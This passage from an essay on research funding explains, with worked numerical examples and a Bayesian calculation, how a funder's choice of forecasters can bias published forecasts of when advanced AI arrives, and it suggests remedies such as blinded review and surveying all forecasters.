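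In a simplified example, half of a field uses method A, which tends to give early dates for advanced AI, and half uses method B, which tends to give late ones. A funder likes A's results and pays for enough staff and computing time to double the output of the researchers who use it. If each new generation of researchers takes up the two methods in proportion to the published work, A's share of researchers rises from a half to two-thirds, then four-fifths, then eight-ninths. This happens without anyone changing their mind or distorting a result, and it would happen faster if employers hired the most productive candidates.

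A funder's choice of forecasters can immediately affect a published forecast. Suppose 20 forecasters have studied when AI will be able to do most jobs, and their median dates are one for each year from 2028 to 2047. The median of the whole group is 2037.5. A funder supports the five with the earliest dates, 2028 to 2032, and they publish a joint median of 2030.

All five funded forecasters could publish their data and code, register their forecasts and answer every critic. A reanalysis would reproduce their median of 2030 exactly, and reviewers would find only honest work. The median for all 20 forecasters is seven and a half years later, but the safeguards can't reveal this because the other 15 never received a grant. Less strict selection would also bias the result. If the funder picked five people at random from the ten with the earliest dates, their median would typically be around 2032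 or 2033.

The funder could reply that it chose the five best forecasters, who happen to expect AI sooner. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since five people picked at random from the 20 would have a median of 2030 or earlier less than 1% of the time. But skill might explain it, because people who follow AI closely may both forecast better and expect faster progress. In that case, 2030 is a better estimate than 2037.5, and forcing the funder to support all 20 equally would make the published forecast worse.

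Track records could help test this reply, but recent ones are mixed, and a single year of fast AI progress can make people who forecast early dates look unusually skilled.

Funders may also be unable to separate skill from agreement in their own minds. Suppose a funder is 80% sure that advanced AI will come early. Half of the applicants are skilled and pick the right side, early or late, 75% of the time, while the rest guess. If an applicant says "early", the funder should put the chance that she is skilled at

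(0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25) / (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.50) ≈ 57%

The same reasoning gives 41% for an applicant who says "late". A funder who was 80% sure of a late date would reverse the two figures. Both funders would sincerely believe they were choosing on merit, but would mostly support people who agreed with them.

A foundation could reduce this problem by hiding applicants' forecasts from the staff who judge their skill. This would work better for newcomers than for well-known forecasters, because people in the field already know the latter's dates. The foundation could also pay for a short survey of all 20 forecasters and print their median beside the headline figure. Readers would then see both 2030 and 2037.5, and the foundation would have to explain why it trusted the five more than the other 15.

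Someone still has to choose the 20 people on the list. If Holman and Bruner are right, earlier grants may already have determined who stayed in the field long enough to be chosen. They caution that independent funding may only seem to promote unbiased inquiry. A new funder that chose the most productive researchers would inherit the effects of the old funder's selection.
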